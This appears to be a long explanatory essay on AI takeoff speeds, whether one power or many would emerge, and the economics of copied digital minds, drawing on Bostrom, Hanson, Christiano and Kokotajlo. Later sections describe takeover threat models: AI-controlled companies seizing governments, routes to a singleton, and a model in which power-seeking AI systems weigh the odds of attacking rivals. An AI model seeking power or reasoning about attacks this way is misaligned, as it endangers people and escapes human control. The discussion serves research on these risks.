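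Yudkowsky rejected the inference that a slightly worse AI would have only slightly less effect. He pointed out that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but they don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano had already answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technological ability, whereas AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so usefulness should rise steadily. This weakens the analogy but does not refute Yudkowsky's underlying point that a small change in design can sometimes produce a mind that is good at far more things.

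To make the disagreement testable, Christiano defined a slow takeoff in terms of economic growth. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, he called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expected output to stay close to its trend until a superintelligence killed everyone.

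Christiano's "slow" takeoff is much faster than Bostrom's. A takeoff lasting a few years would be moderate on Bostrom's scale, and Bostrom thought a moderate takeoff could leave either one power or several. So people who agree with Christiano that progress would be continuous still need a separate argument that the outcome would be multipolar.

The growth test can also miss smooth progress. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI may have little effect on the whole economy until just before it dominates it. Suppose AI produces one ten-thousandth of world output and its contribution grows thirtyfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total output rises by about 3% in the first year and 11% in the second, and more than triples in the third. AI's contribution grows smoothly throughout, but the takeoff counts as fast because output doesn't double over a four-year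 period before it doubles in a single year.

The researcher Tom Davidson modeled a takeoff that is gradual in this sense but still quick. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about his work, reports its main prediction that about three years would pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Four of the six gaps in Bostrom's table were three years or less. The historical evidence is least useful for predicting how many powers would remain after a takeoff at this pace.

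Fast AI progress would also give rival powers little time to respond to one another. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI-driven research would force the world to deal with major problems much faster than its institutions are designed to, without time for long deliberation or trial and error. Rivals that could use sanctions or an alliance to stop a leader over a decade might not manage it in three years.

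### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose the second-best project is four months behind the leader, so it can do today what the leader could do four months ago. If ability doubles every four months, the leader is twice as capable as its rival. If ability doubles every month, the leader is 16 times as capable. If it doubles every week, four months contain about 17 doublings, and the leader is more than 100,000 times as capable. A steady four-month lead that is harmless at the first rate could be decisive at the last, even if neither project makes a sudden jump.

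The power a 16-fold advantage would bring depends on what is being measured. An AI that plays chess 16 times better than a rival may be no better at commanding an army. The leader gains such an advantage only if its lead stays at four months while AI progress accelerates.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI developments, argued in 2019 that a lead could last in this way. He assumed for the sake of argument that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He guessed that a country 30 years ahead of all others in the industrial era could have conquered them. In a world moving 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. He put the chance that a single project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, even in such a gradual takeoff, at 30% or more.

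In January 2021 he withdrew a central step, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 120 ideas its rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 ideas a month, the rival is four months behind. If the whole field speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 300 ideas a month, and the same 120 ideas give the leader a lead of only 12 days. To stay four months ahead, the leader would need 1,200 ideas its rival lacked.

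Whether a leading project can keep its lead depends on where its progress comes from. Kokotajlo compared two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If each project relies entirely on its own discoveries, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from discoveries open to everyone, it is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

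Applied to the four-month lead, the correction can remove the advantage altogether. If the lead shrinks in proportion to the speed-up, it falls to one month when ability doubles monthly and one week when it doubles weekly, so the leader is never more than twice as capable as its rival. The size of the leader's advantage therefore depends on whether the lead shrinks this way or stays fixed.

That could change at Bostrom's crossover. Before it, most of a project's improvement comes from outside work, so rivals who draw on the same work improve at a similar rate. After it, most improvement comes from the project's own AI system, and the leader can keep the results to itself. Kokotajlo thought that doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a decisive advantage. He did not derive this judgment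 from his model.

A reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested that leaks might not keep pace with research either, because spying and leaking depend on people and institutions, which would not speed up as much as AI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help a leader, but he was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. He still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely in this transition than in earlier ones.

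He also doubted that the winner would need to defeat the world's armies. A company could take over its own government through lobbying and activism, helped by its technology, and a lead too small to win a war might be enough for this. He usually imagined that AIs the company had built or bought would already control the company. Even if several powers were equally strong after the takeoff, they might later merge.

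### What a close race can show

Several companies now compete to build the most capable AI models, and so far none has held a lasting lead. Rivals have caught up with one another, as Hanson and Christiano would expect, whereas in a fast takeoff a single project would pull far ahead of the rest. Some developers also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so people outside the leading laboratories can use capable systems too.

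But how often the lead changes is weak evidence of how large the gaps are. Two equally capable companies that release new models in alternate months will swap places every month, even if neither ever gains an important advantage. Comparisons of released models also leave out systems that developers use only internally. In 2019 Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in the transition and keep their innovations to themselves. If one did, the gap could widen while the released models looked as close as ever.

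Competing companies may also not remain independent powers. Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff, which could combine several laboratories in one country into a single project. Between countries, the gap that matters may not be the one between the best two models. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think-tank analysis of how China might react to American superintelligence, treats the size of the capability gap as decisive, rather than the date when someone crosses a threshold. If Chinese AI remained nearly as good as American AI, China would be unlikely to lose its place as a great power. But a small lead could grow rapidly once one group had automated AI research.

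Computing power could also widen the gap. An open-weight model gives everyone the same software, but someone with a thousand times as many computers can run a thousand times as many copies. Once those copies can do research, whoever runs more of them makes faster progress. The owner of the most hardware would then be further ahead than a short lag in software suggests.

In the example, the same four-month lag could mean a factor of two or a factor of 100,000, so even an exact figure for the lag would not settle the matter. A better warning of a breakaway would be how the lag changes as progress speeds up. If ability began to double every month instead of every four months, and the followers were still four months behind, the gap in ability would grow from a factor of two to a factor of 16. If the lag fell to one month, the followers would have kept up, and the gap would still be a factor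 of two.

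## 2014: Wages, wealth and population among many machine minds

If several powers come through the takeoff and none dominates, the outcome depends on how they trade, compete and multiply. In the first part of chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (from p. 159), Bostrom used ordinary economics to work out what such a world might look like. He assumed light regulation, strong protection of property rights, and a moderately fast arrival of cheap digital minds (p. 160). He explained in a note that he started with this scenario because standard economic theory handles it most easily, and that it is not necessarily the most likely or desirable multipolar world. He credited the approach to Robin Hanson, who had published an account of an economy of copied minds twenty years earlier.

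### What a machine costs, and what a person can earn

The argument about wages is that an employer won't pay a person more than the cost of a machine that does the same job equally well. Suppose an accountant charges $40 an hour, and a program that does identical work costs $10 an hour to run. The accountant has to accept $10 or find other work. If the program's running cost falls to 10 cents an hour, so does the accountant's wage. When people compete only with other people, wages can't stay below what workers need to eat, because workers who can't feed themselves can't keep working. Machines don't need food, so competition with them can push wages below what a person needs to live.

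Training doesn't protect the accountant for long either. In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson said an emulation's wage would have to cover the rent of its hardware, its share of the training cost, and whatever extra payment it takes to get two productive emulations competing for the job. A human accountant's degree trains only one person, but the cost of training an emulation can be divided among all its copies. If a company spends $1 million training one emulation and then makes a million copies, training adds one dollar to the cost of each.

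Bostrom saw an exception for work that customers want a human to do. People already pay extra for some handmade goods, and he imagined the same preference for human athletes, artists, lovers and leaders (p. 160). A concert audience might want the performer to feel the music, but engineers might build machines that feel it too, and audiences might prefer a machine that performed much better. He thought it unclear how many jobs such preferences would save.

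He compared human workers to horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, which raised demand for them. Cars and tractors then replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, and owners sold many of the unwanted animals to meatpackers. The economist Wassily Leontief had drawn the same comparison in 1983.

Demand for horses grew before 1915, with little sign of the coming fall. Between 1840 and 1900 the number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold, to more than 21 million, even though railways had replaced stagecoaches. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains that canals and other inventions made horses more productive, and new tasks replaced the ones they lost, until the internal combustion engine arrived as a general substitute. A 1915 tractor sales booklet still said that some horses would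 always be necessary.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, modeled the same reversal for people. At first computers are expensive and do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage over humans. People do the remaining jobs, and their wages rise as computers improve. Eventually computers do most jobs, and wages can then fall as fast as computer prices. A long period of rising wages would therefore be consistent both with this model, in which a collapse follows, and with the optimistic view that wages won't collapse.

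### Living on capital

Bostrom named two differences between people and horses. People own capital, and they can organise politically.

He wrote on page 161 that for a long time about 30% of the world's income has gone to owners of capital and about 70% to workers. If AI counts as capital and can do all human work, the workers' share falls to almost nothing and the owners' share rises towards 100%. Total output would also soar. Suppose it grows 50-fold while the owners' share rises from 30% to 99%. For every $100 of income today, owners receive $30 and workers $70. Afterwards, owners as a group would receive $4,950, or 165 times as much, and workers would receive $50.

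A worker who also owned capital would come out far ahead, but many people own nothing, so a thousandfold return on savings would not help them. Even in Denmark and Sweden, 30% of the population reported negative wealth, often because they were young and had student loans or credit card debt. On page 162 Bostrom listed ways that people without wealth might still prosper. They might belong to a pension scheme that holds investments, although many European schemes pay pensioners out of current workers' contributions and would run out of money if wages vanished. They might receive gifts from the newly rich, or do jobs that customers reserve for humans, which trillionaires could pay well for. The number of American horses recovered to just under 10 million in a similar way, because richer Americans took up riding for pleasure.

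The other difference is that a human-run government can tax the owners and pay everyone a pension. Bostrom estimated the cost in a note to page 163. An annual pension of $90,000 for 7 billion people would cost $630 trillion, ten times the world's output at the time. But output had grown about nineteenfold over the previous century. Two more centuries at that rate would multiply it by about 361, and the same pension would then cost about 3% of it. An intelligence explosion might produce that growth much sooner. With that growth, a government could afford to support everyone, but later writers on gradual disempowerment doubted that people whose labour nobody needs would keep the political power to demand it.

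*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that in a competitive AI economy, humanity would not by default stay in charge by living off its investments, however much it owned at the start. According to the essay, humanity could stay in charge this way, and this is perhaps the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human point of view.

Bostrom had already described one way that human owners' share of wealth could shrink without theft. On page 165 he pointed out that an investor with money and skill can earn more than one with only money. Someone who puts a million dollars into an index fund gets the market return, while a talented entrepreneur with the same million may do much better. Among superintelligent machines, every human would be like the index fund investor. If the machines own property, their wealth grows faster than human wealth, and their share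 of the economy approaches 100%. As with the hobbyists in the earlier growth example, the human share can shrink while human wealth keeps rising.

The gap in returns would close if alignment were completely solved, because people could then have machines manage their savings at no cost and with no conflict of interest. Alignment therefore matters even if no AI tries to seize power, since a slightly disloyal fund manager would gradually drain human wealth.

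All of this depends on secure property. Carl Shulman, whose work Bostrom cites in a note, pointed out that digital institutions might have to stay stable for a very long time by their own clocks. If digital society runs a thousand times faster than human life, it would have to protect the property of a person with 50 years left to live through 50,000 years of its own history. If each of those years carried a 0.01% chance of a catastrophic war, the chance of avoiding one for the whole period would be about 0.7%.

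Hanson was less worried about expropriation. In 1994 he asked what would happen if short people revolted tonight and killed all the tall people. Short people could do this, but they don't, partly because they would fear that another group would be next and partly because some of their best friends are tall. He thought the best way to keep the peace with emulations was to let them live, work, lend and trade through the same institutions as everyone else. His argument holds as long as digital minds depend on the institutions that protect human owners. If they built their own courts and markets, they could ignore human property claims without putting their own property at risk.

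### Copies, clans and the return of subsistence

Bostrom next considered growth in the number of people and machines, which had mattered little to the argument so far. He noted (p. 163) that for most of history humanity lived in an approximately Malthusian condition, in which population grew until most people had barely enough to survive and raise two children. Plagues and wars raised the survivors' incomes for a while, until their numbers recovered. Output has grown faster than population only since the Industrial Revolution.

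He expected the escape to be temporary even without AI. Groups that want many children, such as the Hutterites, a religious community in North America, grow faster than others, and their descendants tend to share the preference. This process takes generations among biological humans. If the human population doubled every 25 years, population growth would take more than 80 years to cancel out a tenfold increase in output.

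Software copies itself much faster. Suppose the number of digital minds doubles every month for a year while output grows tenfold. There are then 2^12 = 4,096 times as many minds sharing ten times as much output, so

output per mind = 10 / 4,096 ≈ 1/410 of its former level,

a fall of about 400-fold. A population that started out comfortable would not get that far. If the minds began with fifty times what they needed to run, the average would reach subsistence after about eight months. New copies could no longer pay for their own hardware and electricity, and the population could then grow only as fast as output, doubling about every 3.6 months instead of every month.

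The example takes the growth of output as given, but the new minds would also work. If each came with enough hardware, energy and materials to produce as much as the others, output would double monthly too and the average would not fall. Bostrom's conclusion depends on production needing something, such as land, that can't be increased as quickly as the number of minds. That seems a safe assumption in the long run on a finite planet, but it gives little indication of how soon the limit would slow the growth of output.

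Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, wrote on Econlib that Malthus's model had been "a colossal failure for centuries" as an account of biological humans. But he accepted that it would finally hold once people could copy minds like software.

Private property offers some protection. On page 165 Bostrom imagined clans that each start with some wealth and choose their own policies on saving and reproduction. Some spend their wealth and end up poor. Others invest but reproduce without limit until their members live at subsistence. Still others let their numbers grow more slowly than their capital, so their members get richer.

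Suppose two clans each have 1,000 members and $1 million, and both earn 5% a year. The prudent clan's population grows by 1% a year, while the copying clan's doubles every year. After five years, each clan owns about $1.28 million, but the prudent clan's 1,051 members have about $1,214 each and the copying clan's 32,000 members have about $40 each. The prudent clan has avoided poverty without having to stop the other clan from copying itself.

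Suppose a government pools the wealth of both clans and divides it equally, giving everyone about $77. The copying clan's members now have nearly twice as much as before, and the prudent clan's members have lost 94% of their wealth. If copying continues, the next equal division will leave everyone even poorer. Bostrom concluded that redistribution among the clans would bring a universal Malthusian condition closer.

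This is hard to reconcile with the generous pension Bostrom thought a rich state could afford. Pensions for a fixed number of people become easier to afford as output grows, but the total cost has no upper limit if every mind that anyone chooses to create receives one. A state could make parents pay for their copies, or limit the pension to biological humans, as he noted on page 167. That would keep the cost down by excluding most minds.

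Bostrom also described how biological humans might live if they too multiplied as far as their resources allowed. They would probably live idly on very small incomes from capital, unable to afford the medicine and virtual worlds around them. In a note, he explained that they might not work because working could leave them poorer, for example if an hour's work paid one cent but required extra food that cost two cents. At the extreme, he imagined minimally conscious brains in vats, slowly saving up to have a robot technician clone them. Because humans reproduce slowly, this warning concerns the very long run, and it assumes that nobody limits population in the meantime.

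### The lives of the workers

Most minds in this economy would be digital workers, so the quality of their lives might matter more than the quality of ours. Hanson (1994) explained in *If Uploads Come First* how their numbers would grow. In his example, a contract lawyer who has become an emulation gets an offer from someone willing to pay for a copy of her. She is neutral about having more people like herself around, so she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. The copy borrows money for its hardware and repays the loan from its wages. She keeps accepting such offers until wages fall to the minimum she would tolerate.

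A few lawyers like her would be enough to bring down wages across the profession. Lawyers who wanted more money would lose their jobs, even though the total number of lawyers would rise, and a large fraction of the remaining lawyers would be copies of one person. Investors would speed this up by lending to capable people who are content with very little. Hanson did not expect emulations to become as poor as possible, because those who copied themselves recklessly would lose out to those who also invested in skills and useful rest. But "frills" that didn't contribute to long-term productivity would disappear.

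His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the resulting society, whose inhabitants he calls "ems". Hanson put billions or perhaps trillions of them in a few dense, hot cities, mostly copies of around a thousand exceptionally productive humans. A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain, so a year or two for us is millennia for them. Ems work for half or more of their waking hours, mostly in beautiful virtual surroundings without hunger, cold or disease. Many are "spurs", copies that do a task for a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed. In *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he said that all humans have to retire quickly, but that collectively they are rich and get richer fast.

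Bostrom described similar possibilities on pages 167 to 169, in much grimmer terms. Raising a human worker takes 15 to 30 years, but an employer can start a new copy of a digital worker as easily as a program and delete it when demand falls. If emulations need sleep, it might be cheaper to erase them every evening and replace them each morning with rested copies. A customer service agent may only need to remember the last twenty minutes. In sensitive jobs, frequent resets would keep workers from plotting against their employers. A typical worker might wake up remembering a long training, a holiday and a rousing speech, work eagerly for one day, and then be erased.

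He thought it would make little difference whether such workers were slaves or free. A free worker on subsistence pay spends it all on staying alive, and an owner would provide the same necessities to a slave. Even if the law guaranteed higher wages, employers could select and copy workers who wanted to give the surplus back.

Hanson wrote that most ems would think it good to be an em, and in his account they remember agreeing to the work they are copied to do. Consent is normally evidence that an arrangement suits someone, because people can refuse. It is weaker evidence here because employers copy only the minds that say yes, so nearly all ems would consent whether their lives were wonderful or barely tolerable.

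A better test is how the workers feel while they work. Surveys find that most people today describe themselves as quite or very happy, but on page 170 Bostrom warned against projecting that onto emulations. Owners could adjust a digital worker's mood with something like drugs or surgery, and in a competitive economy they would choose the most productive mood. That might be joyful eagerness, but it might also be an anxious fixation on not making mistakes. To illustrate the worst case, he imagined someone running on a steep treadmill whose next break, more than 49 years away, is also the moment of death. He didn't predict this, but he said that nobody knows it won't happen. He thought it would be valuable for someone to keep the power to intervene, and for the workers to have a way out if their lives became worse than death.

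Hanson tried to reassure readers about low pay by pointing out that almost all animals that ever lived had near-subsistence incomes, as did almost all humans until a few hundred years ago. The fact that such lives are normal doesn't show that they are good, and Caplan, who criticised the passage on Econlib (2016), thought the attempt backfired. Caplan also questioned the picture of ems with rich personal lives. If investors choose whom to copy, he asked, why wouldn't they choose the most robot-like people, humble workaholics who want nothing for themselves?

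But Caplan thought the scenario was very bright for biological humans. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a short assessment on Bet On It, he complained that only about 2% of the book dealt with them, and that Hanson frightened readers by calling ordinary humans "sidelined". After talking with Hanson, he reported on Econlib that the two nearly agreed. Both expected humans to keep consuming far more than subsistence, while a vastly larger number of intelligent machines earned only enough to subsist. They described the same forecast differently because Hanson counted the machines among our descendants. Anyone who thinks emulations are conscious has to give more weight to the machines' subsistence living, because almost everybody in this world would be an emulation.

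### Does full automation have to lower wages?

Tyler Cowen, another economist, disputed the first step in Bostrom's argument. In remarks quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, he said that smart machines will always complement human labour, though they will change which people they complement. For example, he thought a doctor's account of her work sounded like the job of a therapist, friend and motivational coach. He expected people who work well with machines to become extremely rich and to employ others, for good pay, in something like personal service. Katja Grace replied that once a machine can do everything a person can, it is hard to imagine the person earning more than the machine costs to run. The jobs Cowen described survive only if customers value having a human do them, which is the exception Bostrom allowed for.

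Cowen also appealed to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an hour of machine time earns $1,000 designing drugs or $50 doing accounts, and a person can do the accounts equally well. A company would lose $950 an hour by moving a machine from drugs to accounts, so it pays the person up to $50 instead. This argument works while machines are scarce. But if the company can run another machine for 10 cents an hour, it will keep adding them until machines are doing all the profitable drug work, then give the accounts to a machine too.

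A commenter on *What About the Horses* argued that because starting a new AI worker takes around 20 minutes, a person's comparative advantage has to be large enough to cover the enormous difference in cost between producing a person and producing an AI worker. By the same argument, engines didn't need to be better than horses at everything, because factories could make them so much faster.

The post itself, *What About the Horses*, argues that people and AIs are not perfect substitutes, that people can use new technology and capital in ways that horses could not, and that human owners of AIs will spend some of their gains on things people make. It criticises a simple model by the researcher Matthew Barnett, in which AI workers are perfect substitutes for human ones. The model uses a standard formula that, with capital's usual 30% share, reads

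output = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7, and wage = 0.7 × A × (K/L)^0.3,

where A is technology, K is capital and L is labour, human and artificial together. If AI multiplies L by 100 while A and K stay the same, the wage falls about fourfold, because 100^0.3 ≈ 4. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage returns to where it began, and better technology raises it further. So perfect substitution doesn't by itself ruin wages in this model. But the formula takes the number of AI workers as given. If companies can add as many as they like, they will do so for as long as the wage exceeds the cost of running one more, and the wage ends up at that cost.

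Pay can also rise while labour's share of income shrinks. If output grows a hundredfold and labour's share falls from 70% to 7%, total wages grow tenfold, but if the share falls to 0.07%, they drop to a tenth of their original level. In almost every economic model, full automation raises output and cuts labour's share, but the models differ on which effect is larger.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024), modelled work as tasks of varying complexity, with machines gradually learning the harder ones. If automation proceeds slowly enough, there is always enough work left for people and wages can rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces capital accumulation. *We Won't Be Missed*, by Pascual Restrepo (2025), distinguished work that is essential to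 growth from work that isn't. As computing power expands, machines take over all the essential work, though people may keep some of the rest. Wages approach the value of the computing resources needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

Restrepo's result is close to Bostrom's wage cap, but it makes clearer that the cap depends on the value of computing power. If computing power stays valuable because there is always something important to do with it, a person whose work saves some of it can earn a decent living. If it becomes almost free, the person's wage falls to almost nothing. Bostrom was right that wages could fall below subsistence if machines are very efficient, as he assumed.

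Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that if AI makes capital a full substitute for labour, wealth will concentrate among those who start with the most and save the most, and that a highly progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The tax has to be global because owners can move their capital to countries that don't impose it. In a multipolar world, a government that taxed its machine economy to pay for the pension Bostrom described would face the same pressure from rivals as one that taxed the outsourcers he described.

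As of October 2026, economists had found weaker employment among young workers in some of the jobs most exposed to AI, but no collapse of employment or wages across a whole economy. AI's effect is hard to separate from other causes, such as changes in hiring after the pandemic. The more serious limit is that these figures come from an economy in which machines still can't do most jobs, so they are weak evidence about one in which machines can. Similarly, the number of horses in America was at a record high in 1900, before motor vehicles replaced most of them.

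## 2014 onward: Whether many AIs would stay many, and whether that is safer

In the economic analysis in the first part of chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom assumes that the powers left after the takeoff remain separate. He doubted that they would, and called this competitive society "not necessarily attractive, nor long-lasting" (p. 159). He also wanted to examine the hope that a society of many AIs would keep each member in line, so that nobody would have to make any single AI safe. The last part of the chapter describes three ways that many powers could become one: a further technological breakthrough, the growth of organisations whose members all share a goal, and a treaty.

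### A second breakthrough

Bostrom pointed out (p. 177) that even if no project gains a decisive strategic advantage in the takeoff, a lead of a few days could become very valuable, because research might then run thousands or millions of times faster than it does among humans. A weapon that would take human researchers ten years to develop would take under four days at 1,000 times human speed and about nine hours at 10,000 times. At the higher speed, a project with a three-day lead could finish the weapon more than two days before its rival started on it. Bostrom's example of a breakthrough in this period was self-improving AI, produced by the research of a first wave of emulations.

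The argument works only if the three-day lag does not shrink with the speed-up. Bostrom noted that the advantage disappears if ideas also spread faster, through espionage or otherwise. This point later led Kokotajlo to revise his own argument. If ideas spread 10,000 times faster, three days would shrink to 26 seconds, and the leader would need a breakthrough that was abrupt even by the standards of that time.

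The leader would also have to use its advantage. Bostrom thought this more likely after a second breakthrough than after the first, because decision-makers would have superintelligent advice and less reason to fear retaliation. Losing nine-tenths of their population would hardly deter digital minds that could restore the dead from backups. But backups would also make complete victory harder, because an aggressor would have to find every hidden copy of its rival or seize all the computers those copies could run on.

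### Organisations whose members share a goal

Large organisations waste effort because their members have interests of their own, such as winning promotions or protecting budgets, and supervising them costs money. Carl Shulman argued that among emulations, selection would favour "superorganisms", groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for their clan, as cells do for a body.

Bostrom thought superorganisms would have a particular advantage if the law forbade deleting an emulation against its will. Suppose a firm needs 1,000 digital workers in December and 200 in January, and each costs a dollar a day to run. If the workers insist on staying alive, the firm's January bill is still $1,000 a day. If 800 of them willingly delete themselves, the bill falls to $200 a day. A firm whose workers accept deletion can also try out many variations of them and keep only the best.

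Copying a mind doesn't automatically create this kind of loyalty. Two identical copies that each want to survive will compete for the last computer, whereas two that each want the clan to survive will not. Bostrom therefore emphasised shared goals over shared ancestry (p. 179). A group copied from one person would have a narrow range of talents, though some copies could train as accountants and others as engineers. Giving many different minds the same goal would avoid that limitation, and it is easier than solving alignment completely because any shared goal that holds the group together will do.

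A state could use the same methods to make its police, army and civil service uniformly loyal. Shulman imagined a state making enough copies of one vetted emulation to assign one to every resident. He thought the copies could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state.

More than one organisation could still remain. Two states of equal size, each with perfectly loyal members, could hold each other off indefinitely. A singleton would form this way only if size kept bringing advantages until nobody else was left, or if one state learned the technique well before the others. Bostrom claimed only that removing the internal limits on size could help a singleton to form. He accepted that other changes might favour fragmentation, but he thought that greater uncertainty about the future was a reason to take a singleton more seriously.

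### Unification by treaty

The powers could also unite without anybody winning. Bostrom listed large gains from uniting (p. 180). The powers could avoid wars and arms races, test new AI designs without rushing, guarantee a standard of living, and protect digital workers from abuse. An agent satisfied with a modest share of the universe should prefer a guaranteed share to a fight in which it might get nothing.

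Governments often fail to reach agreements that would benefit all of them, partly because they can't verify compliance. Two nuclear powers might both be better off without their bombs, but each fears that the other will hide some. AI could improve inspections, but it could also make cheating easier to hide, since digital minds designing a weapon might leave hardly any physical trace. Reliable lie detectors would help, but an official could order her subordinates to cheat in secret and then erase her own memory of the order. Regularly testing officials for any intention to cheat could prevent this, if the tests began before anyone had made such arrangements.

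Detecting a violation isn't enough if cheating brings such a large advantage that the cheater won't care that the others withdraw from the treaty. The parties would then need an agency strong enough to enforce the treaty against any of them, which would in effect be a singleton (p. 182). Bostrom gave its builders better odds than we have of making it trustworthy, because they would be more competent and perhaps superintelligent. Such a singleton could limit itself to guaranteeing security, as Bostrom had allowed in his earlier paper, and leave the signatories free to run most of their own affairs.

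The parties would also have to agree on how to divide the gains. If two people could earn a dollar together but each insists on sixty cents, they earn nothing. AI might make such disputes worse, because some machines might be able to make irrevocable commitments and prove they had made them. An AI could commit to rejecting any deal that gave it less than 99% of the gains, leaving its partner to choose between 1% and nothing. The partner could protect itself by committing first to refuse unfair offers. If both commit to incompatible demands, the result might be no deal or total war. Bostrom hoped, but didn't claim to know, that AIs would settle on some norm of fairness.

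Still, he saw no clear reason why the powers would take long to agree if they were ever going to (p. 184). If they never did, he thought they might fight, and the fighting might leave a single victor or never end.

### How long a divided world could last

All three routes assume that a singleton is possible. The blog post *Paths to singleton* describes agents that each try to increase their own power as fast as they can, and separates three cases. Creating a singleton may be too difficult for any agent, so easy that one forms unintentionally, or possible only with extraordinary effort. In the last case, the outcome presumably depends on whether some agent plans far enough ahead to make the effort.

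Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, also distinguishes worlds where technology rules out a singleton from worlds where one is technically possible but politics or something else prevents it. A political balance can hold for decades and then fail, so a world that depends on one remains exposed to all three of Bostrom's routes. A technical barrier would give more lasting protection, but nobody has shown that one exists.

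Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, considers a lasting balance among many AIs the more likely outcome. He expects that doubling a system's intelligence would less than double what it can achieve. He also points to physical limits on how fast anyone can add hardware and to the narrow gaps between competitors. These are reasons to doubt that a leader would pull far ahead of the others, though narrow gaps today are weak evidence about gaps during a takeoff. Physical limits also apply to everyone, so they may do little to restrain a leader that already owns most of the hardware.

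### A model of attack, defence and lag

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tried to calculate the odds in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft they posted in 2023. Their model concerns AI systems that seek power and will attack rivals to get it. It has four quantities:

- takeoff time, until a new system is acting on its own and able to mount an attack or a defence;
- lag, the delay between the start of the first system's takeoff and the start of the second's;
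- attack time, which the first system needs to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disables an undefended rival;
- defence time, which the second system needs to protect itself.

The first system can attack after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The second is safe after the lag, its own takeoff time and its defence time. Takeoff time is the same for both, so it cancels, and a single power wins if

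attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose an attack takes 20 days and a defence takes 10. If the second system lags by 5 days, its defence is ready on day 15 and it survives. If it lags by 15 days, its defence would not be ready until day 25, after the attack.

The model therefore implies that takeoff speed has no effect on how many powers remain, contrary to what Bostrom thought. But this result depends on treating attack time as fixed. If a fast takeoff leaves the leader far more capable than its rival, the leader could probably attack sooner, and takeoff speed would matter. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledged that the course of the takeoff could matter if the chance of a successful attack depended on relative strength.

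Since nobody knows these times, the draft works with probabilities. In one example, someone expects the lag to last months, an attack to take days, and defence to take about half as long as attack. They think there is a 92% chance that either the lag or the defence time alone is longer than the attack time. The probability that one power wins is then at least 92%, because the remaining 8% could go either way. In another example, the lag averages 15 days, attack takes about 30 and defence about 3, and the probability of a single winner drops to about 0.3%. Both figures follow from their assumptions, so the model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for predicting the outcome.

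Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argued provisionally that an attack would probably take less time than either a defence or the lag. In the model, either condition is enough to produce a single winner. They relied partly on research into computer security. Suppose a program has 100 equally obvious security flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have time to find one. The defender has a 99% chance of fixing a different flaw from the one the attacker uses. Defence becomes effective only when the defender can find nearly all the flaws, so large investments may favour defenders even if small ones favour attackers.

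A system that can attack may still decide not to. If p is its estimate of the chance of success, it attacks when

p × value of victory + (1 − p) × value of a failed attack > value of peace.

Suppose an AI system values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 40. It attacks if it thinks its chance of success is above one in three. If sanctions or retaliation reduce the value of a failed attack to zero, it attacks only if it thinks its chance is above 60%. If failure is no worse than peace, any chance of success is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggested making failed attacks worse for the attacker.

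They also found that a system is less likely to attack if it doesn't know whether it is ahead, and less likely to win if it has many rivals. If an attack on any one rival has a 90% chance of success, an attacker has only about a 35% chance of defeating all ten of its rivals, assuming the attacks succeed or fail independently. But if all ten run the same software, one flaw could disable all of them.

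The draft assumes that the AIs don't bargain, and defends this assumption using the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of why rational states go to war. States may hide their real strength, and they may be unable to promise credibly that they won't attack later. In the model, a weaker AI has no reason to make concessions to a stronger one that could accept them and attack anyway. But if AIs can bargain, uncertainty instead makes war more likely, because parties that misjudge each other's strength can miss a deal that both would prefer. Keeping rivals uncertain about who is ahead would then make it harder to reach the treaties Bostrom described, which depend on inspection.

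### The case that many is safer

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively concluded that humanity would be safer with many AIs. They imagined that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one AI wins, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If there are many, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and people may survive by allying with them, just as small states gain influence through coalitions. With 20 AIs, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

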